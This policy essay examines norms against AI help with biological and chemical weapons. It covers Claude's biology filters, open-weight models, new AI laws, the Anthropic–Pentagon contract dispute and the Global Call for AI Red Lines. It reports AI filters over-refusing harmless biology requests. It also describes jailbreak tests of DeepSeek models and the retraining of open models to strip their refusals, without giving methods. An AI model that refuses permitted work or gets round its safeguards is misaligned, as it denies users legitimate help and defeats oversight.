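Much of the knowledge that would help someone make a weapon is also useful for making medicine. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, gives two examples. Developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxins in snake venom. Similarly, nerve agents are closely related to some pesticides, so a chemistry lesson on how those pesticides work also teaches some of how nerve agents work.

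When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent almost every biology question to an older, less capable model. Users complained that harmless requests set off the safeguards, which sometimes stopped their work halfway through. Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules in August and says this cut diverted biology requests by about 85 per cent. The public version still blocks some virology and toxicology requests.

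Even a good filter annoys people, because dangerous requests are so rare that nearly everyone it stops will be innocent. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a model is as accurate as Astra was in OpenAI's tests, where it wrongly refused 2.2 per cent of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, the model would stop practically all of the ten dangerous ones and refuse about 22,000 harmless ones. The one in 100,000 is an invented figure, and test questions are not a fair sample of what people ask.

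Refusing harmless requests could weaken a taboo, because people learn what is shameful partly from what others refuse to do. A student whose question about symptoms is blocked learns only that the software is clumsy. If most refusals seem silly, users may dismiss the serious ones too.

The August change is consistent with both a retreat from the norm and sincere support for it. A realist would expect companies to refuse less as competition grows, and Anthropic did refuse less within two months. But a company that sincerely believed in the norm would also want to fix mistaken blocks. A retreat would be much clearer if Anthropic began to answer questions it still considered dangerous because a rival was answering them.

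Vetted access makes room for some legitimate research, but it requires a company to decide who is legitimate. The Biological Weapons Convention allows research for protective purposes, so state laboratories may lawfully study dangerous pathogens to defend against them. They might do much of the same work to prepare an attack, as the Soviet Union did behind a civilian front organisation. A company that sees only the questions a laboratory asks its AI has little chance of telling defensive research from preparation for an attack.

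Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse the company had disrupted since December, shows how hard it is to judge whether research is meant for a weapon. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, says the users included state-backed research groups. WDBO, an American radio station, reports that one request involved making a virus more harmful. Some scientists do this to learn which natural mutations to watch for, so the request alone does not prove that anyone wanted a weapon.

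Constantin reports that Anthropic justifies its caution partly by citing American intelligence on other countries' weapons programmes. A government under American suspicion could easily conclude that these safeguards serve American policy rather than a shared norm, much as Russia and China dismiss Western findings about cyberattacks. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* argues that perception, rather than capability, may drive the risks from AI and biological weapons. For example, a government that believed a rival was designing pathogens with AI might expand its own "defensive" work, and so confirm the rival's fears. *Trump-Xi Summit* also argues that no government has taken the lead on the problem.

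### One open model may be enough

A developer that publishes a dangerous AI model comes close to handing it to everyone, whereas Finland did not give anyone else landmines when it left the landmine treaty. With an *open-weight* model, the developer releases the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify a copy. The company can't filter what people ask that copy or close their accounts, and people can retrain it to remove its refusals. Someone who wants help with a pathogen needs only one capable model that will give it, even if all the others refuse.

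CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open-weight models and that researchers say this is closing its capability gap with the United States.

Western and Chinese developers have stated different policies on misuse. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits using them for weapons, though Meta cannot check what people do on their own computers. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology, to see what a malicious user could achieve, and concluded that even this version did not reach OpenAI's threshold for High capability. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a standard software licence with no restrictions on use. The Chinese government's AI safety framework of September 2025 was more explicit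 than that licence, warning that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

The clearest measured difference comes from an American government centre that tests AI models. In September 2025 it reported that, when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests and American models with 8 per cent. The centre's parent department promotes American AI, the requests were not only about weapons, and newer models have since replaced all of those tested. The gap is still too large to ignore, but it is better evidence of how much effort the companies made than of what a determined group could do with an open model, because such a group could also remove the safeguards from an American open model.

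A better safeguard for open models is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, found that small models trained without certain biology texts still lacked that knowledge even after a lot of further training on the subject. But the models could use the missing information if given it, for example through a search tool. It is also unclear how well this would work for much larger models, which may be able to infer some of what was left out.

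Restraint by closed developers may therefore only delay access to dangerous capabilities. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported that OpenAI first treated a model as High for biological risk in July 2025. If open models trail by a year or less, people can already download a model about as capable as one that OpenAI would not release without extra safeguards. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treats such an event as being in the future. This may be because OpenAI's threshold was too cautious, because the laboratory work is still too hard, or because very few capable people want to carry out an attack. These explanations have different implications for policy, and we can't determine which is right from the absence of an attack.

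Even a delay has some value, because governments can use the time to stockpile vaccines and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders. The Belfer Center paper also looks at mistakes by distributors, which suggests that distributors could exercise restraint too. The few websites that host most open models could refuse to carry any model that failed an agreed test, though copies would probably circulate elsewhere.

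### What the law requires

American law already makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon, or knowingly help an organisation to do so. Gounder's claim that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails protect against such uses is therefore a little too strong. But the word "knowingly" limits the law, since a company whose model answers millions of questions usually doesn't know what any one user intends. Newer laws try to solve this by giving developers duties that do not depend on intent.

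The European Union has gone furthest, with an AI Act that requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply, and lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those that developers must always consider. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties apply to everyone who offers such models in the EU, including open ones. The EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

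California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must say how they deal with catastrophic risks. One such risk is that a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The bill that New York's legislature first passed would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but negotiators removed this ban from the final version.

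That deletion matters because the California and New York laws mostly require a company to make promises and keep them. A company could therefore avoid most violations by promising little, though its promises would be public. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also tiny for a leading developer.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the EU and 19 other jurisdictions where nobody develops the most advanced models. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it found were in binding law, and outside the EU none of these jurisdictions requires developers to evaluate their models. The jurisdictions' rules address how people use AI systems nearly four times as often as what the systems can do. A government can perhaps wait until a drone or a chatbot's bad advice causes harm and then punish someone,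 but waiting is a much worse plan for a pathogen that spreads.

### Taboo, legal duty or commercial precaution?

The core of this norm is close to a taboo. No leading developer claims a right to help people make nerve agents, or argues that customers should be free to buy such help. When Anthropic's models gave small amounts of help in tests, the company reported it as a failure. But the revulsion behind the norm comes mostly from older taboos against the weapons themselves, and companies give up almost nothing by acting on it.

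In the much larger area around that core, which includes virology and toxicology, companies' behavior looks more like commercial precaution. They weigh benefits against dangers, which people rarely do with something taboo. Anthropic describes the remaining risk of catastrophe from known weapons as "low, but still not negligible", and released the model anyway. That may well be reasonable, given how useful the model is to medicine, but it is a decision about acceptable risk. WDBO reports that the company also plans to sell shares to the public, so it would have a great deal to lose if a customer used Claude in an attack.

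Under OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it announced the change and kept its own protections more cautious than the rival's. This suggests that its restraint is not a taboo, since people who find an act abhorrent don't usually reserve the right to reconsider because a competitor has started doing it. The provision does make sense if the aim is to reduce overall risk, because one company's refusal achieves less once the same help is available elsewhere.

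Outsiders have not punished weak safeguards much either. DeepSeek's models did poorly on tests of their safeguards, but programmers around the world used them anyway because they were cheap and good. If customers had felt about a careless AI developer the way most people feel about a company that sells chlorine to Assad, they would have gone elsewhere.

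## Who could make a red line on AI stick?

States upheld most past norms on weapons, with legal arguments from the Red Cross and pressure from campaigners. A government that accepted a norm could order its army to comply. But private companies build the most capable AI models, and armies use them on terms that the companies help to set. The chemical manufacturers of the 1920s were also private companies, but they wanted to sell more gas. Some AI developers say they want to limit how customers use their products, and they can refuse to supply customers who won't accept those limits.

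| Actor | What it can withhold | Whom it can punish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Models, new versions, technical help | Customers who break the terms | A rival may supply the customer instead |
| Developers' staff | Their labour | Their employer | They rarely see what a military customer does |
| Governments as buyers | Contracts | Developers | They may want the prohibited use themselves |
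| Governments as lawmakers | Access to their market | Companies that operate there | They often exempt their own armed forces |
| Campaigners | Public approval | Companies and politicians who care about it | They have no access to secret programmes |

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tested how much a developer can achieve by refusing. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the main events, which neither side disputes.

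American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

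That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them.

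He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential.

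Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the case against Anthropic, sent Amodei new contract language and told him "we are very close here."

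The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment. A week later Michael said the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026), and the designation under the other law was indeed still in force.

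On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read this law, passed in 2018, as covering manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive. The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law but disagreed with her about the government's motive, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions.

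On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

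### Who should decide what an army may do with a model?

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different kind of reason for each limit. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble those scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would still allow what most people would call mass surveillance.

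He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought today's models were too unreliable. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

The government argued that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier should have no veto. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company for permission if it needed an exception to a red line. A commander in a crisis could reasonably object to that. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

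In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a more moderate version of the government's case. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a military that depends on a supplier needs to know it can use the product for any lawful purpose.

This is a good argument for buying from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker one for labelling as a security risk a company that had stated its conditions openly and offered to help with the switch.

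### Did the dispute help the norm?

Neither side defended the forbidden uses. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Like the diplomats in Geneva, he apparently thought it would look bad to want such weapons.

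The Pentagon still tried hard to avoid putting this in a contract. A buyer who found a use unthinkable would give up little by promising to avoid it. The Pentagon had another reason to refuse, because accepting one supplier's limits would encourage others to add their own. But its behaviour suggests it wanted to keep its options open, which is hard to reconcile with a taboo.

Anthropic doesn't seem to hold a taboo against autonomous killing either. Its objection is a safety limit, because it would disappear if the models became reliable enough and the military had proper safeguards. Its objection to surveillance is closer to a taboo, because better software would make the surveillance more harmful.

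Norms usually gain strength when outsiders punish violators, but here a government punished a company for insisting on a norm. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, a risk other suppliers have presumably noticed. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

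The dispute also brought Anthropic many allies. Former military leaders, 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google supported it in court. Some other supporters, such as the First Amendment Lawyers Association, probably cared more about free speech than about autonomous weapons. Still, the dispute led many people to consider whether a machine should choose whom to kill, which few contract negotiations have done.

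So far the episode has probably made the norm better known but more expensive for suppliers to uphold. If the full appeals court rules for Anthropic, a company that refuses a military use would risk losing the contract but not the rest of its business with the government and its contractors.

### What happened to other companies' pledges

Google made a much broader promise in 2018. About 4,000 employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Other companies took over the work. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge, and its executives partly attributed the change to global competition for leadership in AI.

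OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its Llama models, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors.

OpenAI's 2026 deal with the Pentagon, as OpenAI described it, allows use for all lawful purposes but forbids using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. That ban mostly repeats existing government rules, and no American law requires a person to approve each attack. OpenAI also said it would keep technical safeguards. Amodei dismissed these as "safety theater" in a message to his staff, and he apologised for the message's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

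In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal, an education technology magazine, described that month. The draft ranks human control above capability, and requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than get round the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Rules like these govern whether a model obeys people, so they would not by themselves stop an army from ordering an obedient model to pick targets.

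None of these five companies now refuses all military work. A company loses no business by keeping a pledge until a customer wants what it forbids, and both Google and OpenAI dropped their broad pledges as military demand grew. Anthropic's narrower limits lasted longer, perhaps because the company could keep them and still do nearly everything else the Pentagon wanted.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

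Campaigners want governments to set limits so that companies don't have to uphold them alone. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The call asks governments to agree on clear and verifiable international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories also include Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the OPCW; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

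The campaign held six workshops in five countries. It reports that the same six subjects came up independently at each:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- offensive hacking
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

Workshop participants had chosen to attend events about red lines, so their agreement is weak evidence of what governments would accept. They also agreed on subjects for red lines rather than on rules. The campaign gives examples of possible red lines but does not endorse any particular one, which makes it easy to sign. Campaigners against landmines made a much simpler demand, and it was clear whether a government had met it.

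AI control of nuclear launch is not among the six, though the campaign includes prohibiting it among its examples and says the United States and China have already agreed on that principle. This makes the vague statement that Biden and Xi issued in Lima sound firmer than it was.

Governments have responded mostly with meetings and have not reached the agreement the campaign asked for. By mid-2026 the campaign had talked to diplomats from more than twenty countries and was hoping for a UN resolution or a joint statement by ministers that would start negotiations. Separately, a UN committee voted in November 2025 to hold three days of talks on military AI in 2026. The United States opposed the resolution, though it had supported a similar one in 2024 (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons then produced its mandate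 to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028.

### Which red lines are already law?

Schwab and colleagues searched the rules of twenty jurisdictions for prohibitions on AI. None of these jurisdictions has a leading AI developer. They found 127 prohibitions, counting guidance and unpassed bills as well as law. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. They left out defence and national security rules, so their results don't cover autonomous weapons or nuclear command.

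In the EU, Brazil, Britain and Taiwan, nearly all the prohibitions on subjects proposed for red lines concern manipulation, children's safety or human rights, where lawmakers could extend existing criminal law or online safety rules. Schwab and colleagues think other subjects have few prohibitions because there was no older law to build on. That can't explain why there is only one rule on weapons of mass destruction, because most countries already make it a crime to help build such weapons, with or without AI. Those laws also make having only one AI rule less of a problem than it seems.

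The EU's AI Act contains the largest group of binding bans, restricting practices such as scraping facial images and identifying people in public by their faces in real time. But the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled an argument like Anthropic's. Binding law is strongest on surveillance, which is not one of the campaign's six subjects.

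More than half of the 127 rules specify no way of detecting a breach, and only about eight identify a monitor other than the organisation being regulated. Absolute bans lack a means of detection more often than conditional ones do, in 27 of 39 cases. Schwab and colleagues suggest this is because absolute bans tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing.

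Countries without a leading developer can still threaten to keep a company out of their market. This works best when the company has to change the model itself. If a rule only requires more paperwork, the company can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for the strict countries. Governments can also set conditions on the AI they buy. Japan, for example, makes companies that sell generative AI to its government meet testing requirements. Governments can also use this purchasing power to remove limits, as Hegseth did.

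### Do few suppliers and scarce staff make a difference?

The record so far supports the objection that company pledges fail under pressure. Google and OpenAI dropped theirs, and the Pentagon had a replacement for Anthropic within hours.

The strongest reason to think AI developers could make a red line stick is that very few companies can build the most capable models, and those companies depend on a small number of researchers who could easily find other jobs. The Pentagon found Anthropic hard to give up. It allowed six months to remove Claude from its systems, and by April officials were discussing how the government could use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. News reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Anthropic's leverage helped it keep some government business, but the company did not win back its contract terms.

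Having few suppliers does less to protect a red line than it seems to, because a customer needs only one that will agree. Suppose five companies could do the job, and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is about 33 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if there were only two companies. In practice, the companies' decisions affect one another. If punishing one company for refusing cut each of the others' chance of refusing to 50 per cent, the chance that the remaining four all refused would be about 6 per cent.

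Staff can push several companies toward restraint at once, because they talk to one another and change employers. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to uphold the limits that Anthropic had set, but it did not prevent OpenAI's deal. Google's staff did get their way over Project Maven, but Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. Employees have the most influence when a company badly needs them and can't easily replace them, and they may have less as AI takes over more of their work.

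How much a company's refusal achieves also depends on the use. Surveillance of the kind Amodei described needs a model that can make sense of huge amounts of text, so it would be harder without the best suppliers. A drone that hunts trucks can run on a cheap civilian computer with software from a small team, and armies could adapt an open model without permission. Refusal is most effective against requests for help with nerve agents or pathogens, at least while companies' models are better than open ones, because governments want companies to refuse.

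They can do least about nuclear launch. A government could write simple launch software itself, so a norm would depend on the officers and engineers who run its command system. Those officers and engineers could refuse to build an automatic launch system, but the public might never hear about their refusal, and their superiors could give the job to someone else.
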